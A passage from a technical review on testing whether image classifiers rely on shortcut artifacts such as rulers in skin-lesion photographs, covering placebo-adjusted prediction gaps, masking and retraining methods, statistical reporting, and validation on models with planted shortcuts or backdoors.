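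One example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder that never appeared in training. The model's score for the placeholder is largely arbitrary, so the measured importance is too. The same problem arises when a skin classifier is shown an image with a black rectangle covering a ruler. Its response is a real property of the classifier, but it is weak evidence of what the classifier learned about rulers.

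Counterfactual Training adds a copy of every training text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six collections, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. Different ways of removing a word had given quite different results, and this training nearly eliminated those differences.

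Retraining also lowered the measured importance of words. In one collection of yes-or-no questions, removing the most important words that a random search could find lowered a standard model's confidence by 55.8 points and a retrained model's by 31.6. Unfamiliar input probably explains some of the 24-point difference, but the retrained model may also have learned to spread its reliance over more words.

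In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) applied the idea to images. In half of the training batches, they set a random share of the pixels to zero, up to 30% for the larger images, and expanded a few of those pixels into squares up to 10 pixels wide. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on a set of food photographs.

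Retraining made the most useful difference when the pixels removed were ones that counted against the predicted label, which should raise the label's score. In the ordinary network the score fell at once, presumably because the damage from the edit outweighed the gain. In the retrained network it rose first and fell later. An artifact test needs to be able to show such a rise, or it would miss a ruler that a classifier treats as a sign of a benign spot.

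The kind of mask used in training mattered. A network trained with random rectangles kept its 83.5% accuracy on the food photographs, but its score fell as soon as Brocki and Chung removed scattered pixels. They also warn that random masks prepare a network only for random edits, not for edits optimised to mislead it.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the audited model on randomly masked inputs and then limit the test to the same amount of masking. For example, if training hid at most 10% of a 1,000-pixel image, the test removes at most 100 pixels. When an explanation marks 400 pixels as important, the test repeatedly removes a random 100 of them and averages the results.

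The F-Fidelity paper checks its method by mixing increasing amounts of random noise into an explanation, so the correct ranking is known in advance. The table shows how well four tests recovered that ranking by removing important pixels from images. A score of 1 means the correct order and −1 the exact reverse; the published scores have the opposite signs. Grad-CAM is an attribution method that highlights broad regions. Partial removal is the F-Fidelity test without the fine-tuning or the limit.

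| Explanation and collection | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best overall, but partial removal matched it in three of the four rows. So removing less of the picture seems to have helped more often than fine-tuning did. ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM explanations almost backwards on CIFAR-100, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to label leakage and possibly to incomplete training.

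### Why random masks leak less

ROAR's masks depend on the content of the picture, so the holes can reveal the label, as in the left-or-right example. Random masks are chosen independently of the picture, so I(C; M), the notation used for ROAR for the information that the mask carries about the class, is zero. A network trained with random masks can learn that holes occur, but it can't learn to associate particular holes with particular labels.

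This protects the training but not the test that follows. A mask that exactly covers a ruler has the ruler's shape, and a network that has seen rulers in ordinary photographs may recognise the outline. The ResNet-50 that Balasubramanian and Feizi tested after training with grey patches still seemed to use the mask's shape for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths.

Training masks for a ruler test should resemble the test mask in shape and size, be placed at random, and appear equally often in both classes.

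### Which model the result describes

Layer masking and token dropping use the audited model's own weights, so the results describe the model that a clinic runs. Both methods need access to the network's internal layers, which a service that only accepts images does not provide. They can also only remove parts of an image, not make other kinds of edits.

Training on masked inputs may change what the model relies on. Suppose a random mask covers the spot in a photograph of a melanoma and leaves a ruler visible. The label is still "melanoma", so training rewards the network for using the ruler. When the mask covers the ruler instead, training rewards it for using the spot. It is therefore hard to predict whether reliance on the ruler will rise or fall, and unchanged accuracy wouldn't show which had happened.

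One option is to train a model on masked inputs and deploy that same model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) recommend this for text classifiers in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the words in the other half, from none to all. Across 16 datasets, this did not lower performance on intact texts, although training took up to about twice as long.

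They also test whether masked texts have become familiar to the network by comparing its internal activity on them with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. Passing this test doesn't prove that an input is familiar, but failing it suggests that the input is not. A simpler check is to mask the whole text. A model should still do at least as well as always giving the most common answer, but their ordinarily trained models did worse. An auditor could run the same check on an image classifier by giving it a completely blank picture.

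An auditor who receives a finished model cannot change how it was trained. Fine-tuning a copy on masked images, as in F-Fidelity, can suggest whether the original's gap was mostly a reaction to the edit, but a small gap in the copy does not rule out shortcut reliance in the original.

### Why pasted objects are harder

These methods reduce the disruption from a missing region, but a pasted ruler still has to be fed to the network as pixels, with its hard edges and wrong lighting.

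Instead of inserting a ruler, a researcher can sometimes start with photographs that contain a real one and drop its tokens. This avoids pasted edges, but it measures the effect of removing a ruler, which can differ from the effect of adding one. If the spot alone gives a photograph a melanoma score of 0.99, removing the ruler will hardly change the score, even if adding the same ruler would raise a plain mole's score from 0.10 to 0.40.

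Dropping whole patches is also imprecise for thin objects. Suppose a ruler 10 pixels high runs across a picture 224 pixels wide, divided into 16-pixel patches. If the ruler fits within one row of patches, dropping that row removes 14 tokens, and about 38% of the lost pixels are skin. If it straddles two rows, dropping both removes 28 tokens, and about 69% of the lost pixels are skin. Layer masking works on single pixels, so it can follow the ruler's outline.

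Training is difficult to combine with insertion tests. To make pasted rulers familiar to the network, a developer would have to paste them at random into training pictures of both classes. This would break the link between rulers and melanoma, as targeted data augmentation does to repair the shortcut, so the test would no longer measure the original reliance. The developer could instead paste blank strips at random and leave the real rulers alone, which would make pasted edges familiar while keeping the ruler shortcut in the data. However, the network might then learn to discount only objects that look pasted, which is also a risk with targeted data augmentation.

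## Calculating the placebo-adjusted gap and checking it on models with known reliance

A finished network still has to process a pasted ruler as pixels, so a test that adds an artifact depends on subtracting the effect of a placebo. The quantity to calculate is the *placebo-adjusted gap*:

adjusted gap = average over all photographs of [f(photograph with artifact) − f(photograph with placebo)]

Here f is the model's score, such as the probability of melanoma, and both copies come from the same photograph.

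### Why the clean photograph drops out

The formula is the prediction gap for the artifact minus the prediction gap for the placebo. Each of those gaps starts from the unedited photograph, which appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[f(artifact) − f(clean)] − [f(placebo) − f(clean)] = f(artifact) − f(placebo)

Gurram's Evidence Sensitivity Gap is one example of a placebo-adjusted gap. Another is Mohammad and Younis's measure of reliance, the error rate after a misleading edit minus the error rate after a control edit. In one of their tests, they erase an object and ask whether it is there. As the control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent from the same edited picture, so any traces of the editing are identical in both terms.

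The cancellation works only for signed differences. Suppose a mole scores 0.20 when clean, 0.10 with a blank strip and 0.30 with a ruler. The adjusted gap is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A researcher using absolute changes would get 0.10 for both the ruler and the strip, and conclude that the ruler has no effect of its own.

Absolute changes also make erratic models look better than they are. For example, adding a ruler might raise each of two classifiers' average scores by 0.10, while adding a blank strip leaves them unchanged. One classifier is steady and responds the same way to every photograph. The other is erratic, so any edit also shifts its score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

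| Classifier | Average absolute change, ruler | Average absolute change, strip | Difference | Signed adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Erratic | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Both classifiers rely on rulers equally, but when reliance is measured by absolute changes, the erratic one seems to rely on them only a fifth as much. Its random movements add to both columns and hide most of the ruler's effect. Without the placebo, the erratic classifier instead seems to respond almost twice as strongly to rulers as the other one. In a test of whether a model uses genuine evidence, this error would make the erratic classifier look better.

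### Flip rates and models that disagree with themselves

A flip rate, the share of answers that change, has the same weakness. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this on language models that make clinical decisions from written cases. They ran one model ten times on each of 16 unchanged cases, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs. Across six models, this rate, which they call the instability floor, ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the models to always choose the most likely word removed the differences in three of four models they ran themselves, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave different decisions across runs.

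They also derived how a real effect shows up in a flip rate. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of a "yes" before and after a change to the input. Then:

expected flip rate = ½ × [2p₁(1 − p₁) + 2p₂(1 − p₂)] + (p₂ − p₁)²

The part in square brackets is the sum of the two floors. If a vision-language model calls a mole malignant 50% of the time in the clean image and 60% of the time when a ruler is added, the floors average 0.49 and the ruler adds only 0.10² = 0.01, so nearly all of the 0.50 flip rate is noise.

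Subtracting the flip rate for a placebo does not repair this. Working through the same algebra with three versions of the photograph gives:

flip rate for ruler − flip rate for placebo = (p with ruler − p with placebo) × (1 − 2 × p clean)

At a clean probability of 0.20, the result is 60% of the true difference. At 0.50, it is zero no matter how strongly the model relies on rulers, and above 0.50 its sign reverses. A model that guesses at random on clean photographs would therefore pass any shortcut test based on flip rates.

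An image classifier usually gives the same output every time, so p is either 0 or 1 for each photograph. The flip rate is safe to use as long as the classifier calls every clean photograph benign, because flips can then go only one way. If it calls some clean photographs benign and others melanoma, the flip rate adds flips in both directions together when they should offset each other.

If only final answers are available, the researcher can compare the ruler copy with the placebo copy and count the disagreements in each direction. Suppose the model gives the two copies different answers for 40 photographs, and in 31 of them it calls only the ruler copy malignant. If the ruler made no difference, each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.0007. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a signed test of this kind, which needs only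 one run per copy. They warn that it can miss effects that cancel, for example if rulers raised the score of pale spots and lowered that of dark ones. Separate results for each diagnosis or skin tone would help reveal such effects.

### A correction that halves the raw gap and leaves the shortcut alone

Suppose a developer finds that rulers raise a classifier's melanoma score on harmless moles and trains the classifier further to correct this. The table gives the average scores on the same moles before and after the correction.

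| | Clean | Neutral strip | Ruler | Raw gap | Gap for strip | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| After | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The correction reduced the raw gap by 61%, from 0.18 to 0.07, but the whole fall of 0.11 came from removing the classifier's sensitivity to pasted strips. Its response to rulers did not change. Training on photographs with blank strips pasted in at random could produce this result. A developer without a placebo would probably report that the shortcut was mostly gone.

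That is still an improvement, because the classifier may now be less disturbed by a plaster or the edge of a label. But a developer who wants to remove the ruler shortcut has to try something else, such as balancing the number of rulers between the two diagnoses.

The conclusion changes a little if the developer measures scores in log odds. Treating every mole as if it had the average score gives:

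- before: ln(0.38/0.62) − ln(0.31/0.69) = −0.49 + 0.80 = 0.31
- after: ln(0.27/0.73) − ln(0.20/0.80) = −0.99 + 1.39 = 0.39

On this scale, the response to rulers grew by about a quarter. The ruler multiplied the odds of melanoma by 1.36 before the correction and by 1.48 afterwards. Both descriptions are correct, because a 0.07 increase in probability changes the odds more when it starts from 0.20 than when it starts from 0.31.

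A developer who calculates the gap in both probabilities and log odds can pick the figure that looks better, so the scale should be chosen before anyone sees the scores. Probabilities suit a clinic that acts when the score passes a fixed threshold. Log odds suit comparisons between models whose clean scores differ, or between photographs that are easy and hard for the model to classify.

The average gap can have a different sign in probability than in log odds. Suppose one mole scores 0.01 with the strip and 0.001 with the ruler, while another scores 0.50 with the strip and 0.60 with the ruler. The average change from strip to ruler is +0.05 in probability and −0.95 in log odds, because the first mole's drop is tiny in probability but large in log odds.

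Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate the effect of a policy by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. This method assumes that, without the policy, both groups would have changed by the same amount. That assumption may hold for the logarithm of wages but fail for wages, or the reverse. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that it holds on every scale only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes, which is often demanding.

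In a real study, the researcher should convert each photograph's score to log odds before averaging. If every mole scores 0.31, the average log odds are −0.80, but two equal groups scoring 0.02 and 0.60 have the same average score and average log odds of −1.74. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log odds, so the researcher also has to decide in advance how to cap them. Commercial services that round their scores to two decimals can produce these values.

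### What the subtraction assumes

The adjusted gap equals shortcut reliance only under an assumption. Call the effect of the edit's oddness o and the effect of the ruler as a ruler r. Then:

- f(placebo) = f(clean) + o
- f(artifact) = f(clean) + o + r

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves r, provided o is the same for both edits and the two effects are additive.

Whether the placebo and the ruler are equally odd depends on the choice of placebo. A strip with fainter edges than the ruler has a smaller o, so some general sensitivity remains in the result. Even with a perfect placebo, the effects of oddness and the ruler may not add up, because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. For example, oddness might multiply the odds of melanoma by 9, and the ruler might multiply them by 9 again.

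| Clean score | With strip | With ruler | Adjusted gap | Ruler's effect without any oddness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.50 | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.088 | 0.400 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.088 |

The classifier relies on rulers equally in every row, but the adjusted gap shrinks from 0.400 to 0.011 because the strip has already pushed the score close to 1. For a shortcut that lowers the score, the gap shrinks in the same way when the score is already close to 0. If rulers mark benign spots in the training data, pasting one beside a mole that already scores 0.02 cannot lower the score by more than 0.02.

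In log odds, the adjusted gap in this example is ln 9 = 2.20 in every row, because the effects were set up to multiply the odds. In another model, the effects might add on the probability scale, or on neither scale, so it is worth testing photographs with middling scores and checking whether the adjusted gap changes with the clean score.

Measuring directly whether the effects add up would require four versions of each photograph: clean, odd only, ruler only, and both. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) could make only three of the four equivalent versions for text in *ChainCheck*, which tests systems that judge whether a set of passages contains every fact needed to answer a question. To break the chain of facts, they replaced a name in one passage. As a placebo, they made the same replacement in two passages, which kept the chain intact. They could not break a chain without editing something,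 so they could not tell whether the effects of the edit and of the break influence each other, and they warn against treating the two as parts of one total.

Their placebo also changed twice as many passages as the real edit. When they matched the number of edits on one dataset, the measured response to the broken chain rose for every system, so the oversized placebo had made the systems look less responsive than they were. A blank strip larger than the ruler would likewise make an image model look less responsive to the ruler than it is.

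With photographs, the missing version is sometimes available. A photographer can lay a real ruler beside a mole and take the picture again, much as Winkler, Fink and colleagues photographed spots before and after drawing on the skin. If oddness and the ruler's effect add up, then:

f(photo with real ruler) − f(photo without) ≈ f(pasted ruler) − f(pasted strip)

A second photograph also differs slightly in angle and light, so the photographer should take another without the ruler to show how much the score varies between ordinary retakes.

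### Draws, intervals and what to report

Using a single placebo per photograph adds noise, because the model's response depends on where and how the researcher pastes it. Mohammad and Younis made two placebo edits of each picture by filling in object-sized areas of background, and tested two small vision-language models. The average of the two edits moved the log odds by 0.32 to 0.41, but the two edits of the same picture differed by 0.14 to 0.18, so the measured placebo effect could change by close to half depending on which edit is used. This noise was unimportant in their case because erasing the object moved the log odds by 2.8 to 3.8, but it would be comparable to a ruler effect of 0.31.

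Pasting four or five placebos separately into each photograph and averaging their scores reduces this noise, and four independent draws halve it. The ruler scores also need averaging over several makes and positions, since only four of the six scale bars that Winkler, Sies and colleagues pasted onto moles caused a large drop in accuracy.

More draws do not replace more patients. Ten strips on each of 100 moles give 1,000 scores but still only 100 moles. Photographs of the same patient also tend to produce similar gaps, because the skin, camera and lighting are the same. To account for this, the researcher calculates the confidence interval by resampling patients:

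1. Draw patients at random, with repetition allowed, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Take every photograph of each drawn patient, keeping its clean, placebo and ruler versions together.
3. Calculate the adjusted gap for this new set.
4. Repeat the first three steps about 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose the adjusted gap varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 170 independent photographs, the interval would extend about 0.03 on either side of the average, enough to distinguish a gap of 0.07 from zero. If each patient contributes five photographs and the correlation between their gaps is 0.5, the same precision requires about three times as many photographs, or roughly 100 patients.

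Keeping the versions of each photograph together matters because most of the variation between photographs affects every version. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* kept each example's real and no-change edits paired in a randomization test. If chance had decided which of each pair counted as the real edit, a difference as large as the observed one would have arisen less than once in 1,000 times.

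The report should give the clean, placebo and artifact scores as well as the adjusted gap. In the ruler example, a reader who saw only the adjusted gap might think the correction did nothing, while one who saw only the raw gap might think it removed most of the shortcut. With all three scores, a reader can see what changed and recalculate the gap on another scale.

### Testing the test

The calculation can be correct and still mislead if the placebo is poor. A researcher can find out by running the whole test on models whose reliance is already known. This requires training them on purpose:

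- The *planted model* learns from photographs in which rulers appear mostly beside melanomas.
- The *balanced model* learns from photographs in which rulers appear equally often with both diagnoses.
- The *ruler-free model* learns from photographs without rulers.

A valid test should show a large adjusted gap for the planted model and almost none for the other two. The scores below are invented to show the pattern.

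| Model | Clean | Blank strip | Ruler | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Balanced | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Ruler-free | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The ruler-free model is a harder test of the placebo than the balanced model. The balanced model saw rulers in training, so its raw gap may already be small. The ruler-free model has never seen one and may react strongly, as the network trained without dark corners did when Pewton and colleagues showed it photographs that had them. None of its raw gap of 0.13 comes from a learned shortcut, so a good placebo should account for nearly all of it. If its adjusted gap were 0.06 instead of 0.01, a gap of 0.07 in an audited classifier would be weak evidence of reliance.

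### Ink in different proportions

Pfau and colleagues built such models from 12,563 skin photographs with seven diagnostic labels. They trained the baseline model on the original collection, in which ink weakly predicted the diagnosis. For the balanced model, they used every photograph with ink and, for each diagnosis, half as many without ink, so that ink no longer predicted the diagnosis. They trained a third model on only the 8,319 photographs with ink. The three models had similar average AUCs, between 0.746 and 0.757.

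The check measured how much of each prediction an attribution method assigned to the inked pixels, instead of pasting ink into clean photographs. This share varied less between diagnoses in the balanced model (variance 0.003) than in the baseline (0.007). The difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant (P = 0.33), so the check did not clearly separate the model trained on uneven ink from the one trained on balanced ink.

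Another of their experiments separated the two more clearly. They replaced everything except the ink with the photograph's average colour. The baseline model kept its original prediction for 52% of the pictures, although the spot was gone. The balanced model switched to "Other", a class for rarer diagnoses, for 79% of them, so it kept its original prediction for at most 21%. "Other" is a sensible answer to a picture with no spot in it, but this model could also predict it for any strange picture. A version with random marks of another colour in place of the ink would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

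Ink is only modestly more common in images of melanomas (58%) than in images of moles (48%), which also limits how large a gap we can expect to find. If a model that had to choose between these two classes gave ink exactly the weight the data justify, seeing ink would multiply its odds of melanoma by (58/42) ÷ (48/52) ≈ 1.5. That would raise a score of 0.20 to about 0.27, an increase equal to the adjusted gap in the ruler example. A shortcut this weak is a realistic target, and a test that detects only extreme reliance would miss it.

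### Planted tags and hidden triggers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted much stronger shortcuts. They altered X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs, by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty. They then measured how strongly a model relied on the planted feature:

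spurious score = share of pictures that the model moves to the planted class when the feature is added

The calculation leaves out pictures the model already assigned to that class. Models with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the feature, and models scoring below 0.1 for every feature and class counted as normal. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a longer version of the paper, also reports training five models for each condition from different random starts.

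The spurious score counts only flips towards one class, which avoids the problem of flips in opposite directions. It has no placebo, but the normal models partly serve as one. The same tag moved less than 10% of their pictures to the planted class, so the tag's presence alone explains little of a score above 0.85. The comparison is imperfect because the relying models had seen the pasted tag in training and the normal models presumably had not. A model trained with the tag spread evenly over all classes would have separated familiarity with the tag from reliance on it.

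Adebayo and colleagues used these models to check attribution methods by comparing each method's map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the similarity between the two maps, where 1 means identical, for models that relied on the tag and for models that did not.

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays, relied on tag | Hand X-rays, did not | Dogs, relied on tag | Dogs, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
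| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the methods highlighted the tag almost as much when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it, and the plain gradient highlighted it more. A researcher who had tried the methods only on models that relied on the tag would not have noticed, because they all seem to work on those models. Checking an edit test only on planted models can hide the same problem, because a test that gives a large gap for every model also gives one for those.

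Yang and colleagues created an even clearer case with a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that an attacker builds into a network. They blended a watermark into a tenth of the training pictures and relabeled those pictures as one target class, whatever they showed. The table gives the share of watermarked test pictures that each network assigned to the target class, and its accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The ranges cover watermarks from faint to fully visible.

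| Collection | Ordinary network, watermarked | Backdoored networks, watermarked | Ordinary network, accuracy | Backdoored networks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 99.3–100% | 94.3% | 92.8–93.7% |
| Traffic signs | 0.1% | 99.2–100% | 97.3% | 96.5–97.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 98.7–100% | 72.4% | 71.3–71.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures would hardly reveal the backdoor, but a single edit, adding the watermark, reveals it. The ordinary networks almost never predicted the target class on watermarked pictures, so general sensitivity to the edit cannot explain the backdoored networks' result. The watermark may still have shifted the ordinary networks' scores without changing their predictions, or changed their predictions to some other class.

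A backdoor is easy to detect because the altered labels train the network to follow the watermark even when it contradicts the rest of the picture. A ruler usually appears beside a real melanoma, so a network can learn to use both the ruler and the lesion and rely on the ruler only a little. A test that detects the backdoor could still miss this weaker reliance, so passing the backdoor check is a minimum requirement.

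Altering fewer training pictures makes the backdoor check harder. When Yang and colleagues watermarked only one in 1,000 training pictures, the watermark still sent 97.5% of CIFAR-10 test pictures to the target class, but only 74.5% of the traffic signs. Researchers can also use backdoored models to check edits that remove an artifact. Because the clean version of each watermarked picture exists, they can compare the model's score after an image editor erases the watermark with its score on the true original, and any difference comes from the editor.

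### Shortcuts of graded strength

Testing models with intermediate reliance shows whether a test's values rise as reliance increases. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator that redraws a chest X-ray as if the beam had come from the other direction. They trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), using ten strengths of planted correlation between the beam's direction and the disease. Changing the direction altered 11% of predictions in the classifier without a planted correlation and 47% in the one with the strongest. The classifiers' AUC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

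The test gave 11% even when nobody had planted a shortcut. Some of that may be the effusion classifier's reaction to a redrawn picture, and the generator may also have altered the fluid. A separate classifier confirmed the new direction in 99.6% of the redrawn X-rays but found the original effusion status in only 72.6%, although some of that shortfall must come from its own mistakes. Running the effusion classifier on each X-ray redrawn with its direction unchanged would provide a placebo for every strength of correlation.

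Subtracting 11 from 47 gives a gap of 36 points. Like the comparison with a ruler-free classifier, this subtraction works only if both models react equally to the edit. Also, because these are flip rates, equal increases in reliance may not produce equal increases in the gap.

### Comparing the gap with errors on real pictures

An auditor who cannot train reference models can check whether the gap predicts mistakes on unedited pictures. Mohammad and Younis measured the reliance of nine vision-language models on 100 edited pictures, and fixed their predictions before running the models on the test photographs. Models that relied more on pasted words also tended to be misled more often by real handwritten stickers, with a rank correlation of 0.93. On web pictures chosen because they make models report absent objects, the correlation between mistakes and reliance on the surrounding scene was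 0.80.

Traces of the erased objects inflated the measured reliance but had little effect on the models' ranking. A detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 edited pictures. Leaving those pictures out lowered the average reliance of 30 models from 0.274 to 0.228, and the rankings with and without them had a correlation of 0.97.

The size of the gap was a less reliable guide than the order. Mohammad and Younis combined it with each model's ordinary error rate to predict errors on test sets where 80% of the questions were misleading. For one collection, they predicted an average error of 31.3%, and the actual average was 26.4%. For COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, they predicted 37.0%, but the actual average was 7.8%. About 70% of the misleading COCO questions were so easy that every model answered them correctly.

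## What a prediction gap can and cannot show

In the ruler example, the classifier gave harmless moles an average melanoma score of 0.20, which rose to 0.31 with a blank strip and 0.38 with a ruler. A researcher could draw conclusions ranging from the output having changed to the classifier misdiagnosing patients because of rulers. The table lists six conclusions, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each one needs.

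| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The output moved under this edit | Edited pairs, plus repeated runs on unchanged images if the model's answers vary by chance |
| It moved more than under placebos | Placebo edits of the same images, and a confidence interval for the difference |
| The model responds to the artifact's content | Several dissimilar placebos with smaller effects, and a model trained without the artifact that responds less |
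| It uses the artifact on unedited images | Photographs of the same subject with and without a real artifact |
| It learned this from a correlation in its training data | The training data, and models trained without the correlation that respond less |
| It makes errors because of the artifact | Labelled, unedited images with and without the artifact, including some where it points to the wrong label |

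A larger change in a model's prediction does not necessarily mean stronger reliance on a shortcut. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) divides a model's response to an edit into the three parts in its title. In one experiment, uncovering pictures in nested patches raised the total response by about 80%, but most of the increase was contradiction and fragility rather than evidence for the prediction.

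Pasting a ruler into a photograph can show that the classifier responds to rulers, but not that it uses them in ordinary photographs. When the same mole can't be photographed with and without a real ruler, researchers can check indirectly whether models with larger prediction gaps make more mistakes on photographs with real artifacts, as Mohammad and Younis found with handwritten stickers.

An auditor can call the ruler a shortcut only if they know that it predicted the label in the training data. Without those data, they can report that the classifier relies on rulers, but not why. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* is suitably cautious in stating that a response to a non-causal feature "might indicate" a learned spurious correlation.

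Changing the correlation and retraining gives stronger evidence of shortcut reliance than a prediction gap alone. Xing and colleagues planted correlations between an X-ray's direction and a disease, then tried to repair the resulting classifiers by adding X-rays redrawn from the other direction to the training data. With the strongest correlation, the share of predictions that changed when they flipped the direction fell from 59.3% to 11.5%. The same generator made the training and test edits, though, so some of the fall could come from training on its images rather than from relying less on direction.

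Even a real shortcut may cause few errors. Suppose a clinic flags every mole that scores above 0.50, and a ruler beside a mole adds 0.07 to its score. Only moles that would otherwise score between 0.43 and 0.50 are newly flagged. If 4% of moles fall in that range and a quarter of moles have a ruler beside them, rulers cause ten extra false alarms per 1,000 moles (0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01).

An ordinary accuracy test can miss those errors because, as Xing and colleagues point out, the shortcut also helps the model on test images that contain the same correlation as the training images. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on editing chest X-rays, describes a more direct test called ShorT, which checks whether encoding an attribute such as age makes a model less fair across groups. The equivalent for rulers would be to compare error rates, within each diagnosis, between photographs with and without a ruler.

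A model can also make errors because of an artifact without having learned a correlation between the artifact and the diagnosis. This probably happened with the network that was trained on photographs without dark corners and then called nearly every spot with large dark corners a melanoma.

### False alarms that survive a placebo

The ruler may be more conspicuous than the placebo. Suppose blank strips that differ from the surrounding skin by 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80 in brightness raise the melanoma score by 0.06, 0.12 and 0.24, and a ruler that differs by 0.60 raises it by 0.18. A researcher who tried only the 0.40 strip would calculate an adjusted gap of 0.06 (0.18 − 0.12) and suspect a shortcut. Testing all three strips would show that the score rises by 0.03 for each 0.10 difference in brightness, which predicts the ruler's effect of 0.18.

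The ruler may also resemble a real sign of disease. Some melanomas have dark streaks at their edges, and a classifier could mistake the ruler's tick marks for them. Subtracting the effect of a blank strip does not remove this response, because the strip has no marks. The ruler-free model could make the same mistake, so testing it can reveal the problem, but removing rulers from the training data would not solve it.

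Editing an image with a generative model may itself change the signs of disease. Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, used diffusion models to add fluid around the lungs to chest X-rays, and a separate classifier to score 14 other findings, such as an enlarged heart, before and after. Ideally, those scores would have stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median change was 0.46 with ordinary editing and 0.20 with a method designed to limit such changes. Scores tended to change more for findings that often accompany fluid in real X-rays. The classifier may have reacted to the edited images being unusual, so the edits may have altered the findings less than these figures suggest.

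The same could happen when a researcher adds an artifact. An image editor told to insert a chest tube may also add fluid, because the two often occur together. A classifier that then predicts fluid is correct, but the change in its prediction could be mistaken for reliance on the tube. Subtracting the effect of a sham edit that leaves the X-ray unchanged doesn't correct this mistake, because the sham edit adds neither the tube nor the fluid.

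Alavi checked for unintended changes after testing for shortcuts. The statistical test supported the hypothesis that classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, respond to whether the picture shows a man (p = 0.003). But a separate audit flagged 11 of the 33 edits as changing the person's hair colour or identity, so Alavi dropped the hypothesis. The audit wrongly flags up to 12.5% of good CelebA edits, which would explain at most about four of the 11. The hypothesis could still be true, because blond men are rare in CelebA and a classifier trained to recognise blond hair could well use gender as a shortcut.

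### Why a test can miss reliance

A test can fail because a second cue carries the same information. The table shows the melanoma scores for one spot under each condition from two imaginary classifiers that each use both rulers and surgical ink.

| Classifier | Neither | Ruler only | Ink only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Needs both cues | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

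If the photograph contains both a ruler and ink, erasing the ruler lowers the first classifier's score by only 0.02, while erasing both lowers it by 0.40. For the second classifier, adding a ruler to a plain photograph doesn't change the score, but erasing the ruler from a photograph that also contains ink lowers it by 0.40. Testing both the addition and the removal of the ruler would reveal both kinds of reliance.

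Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, separate such cases by measuring a feature's effect alongside every combination of other features:

- uniqueness = smallest effect
- redundancy = effect on its own − smallest effect
- synergy = largest effect − effect on its own

They measure effects as reductions in prediction error, but the same arithmetic works for scores. For the first classifier, the ruler's effect is 0.38 alone and 0.02 beside ink, so its uniqueness is 0.02, its redundancy is 0.36 and its synergy is zero. For the second, uniqueness and redundancy are zero and synergy is 0.40. They also prove that some standard methods, which give each pair of features a single number, can completely miss a three-way combination.

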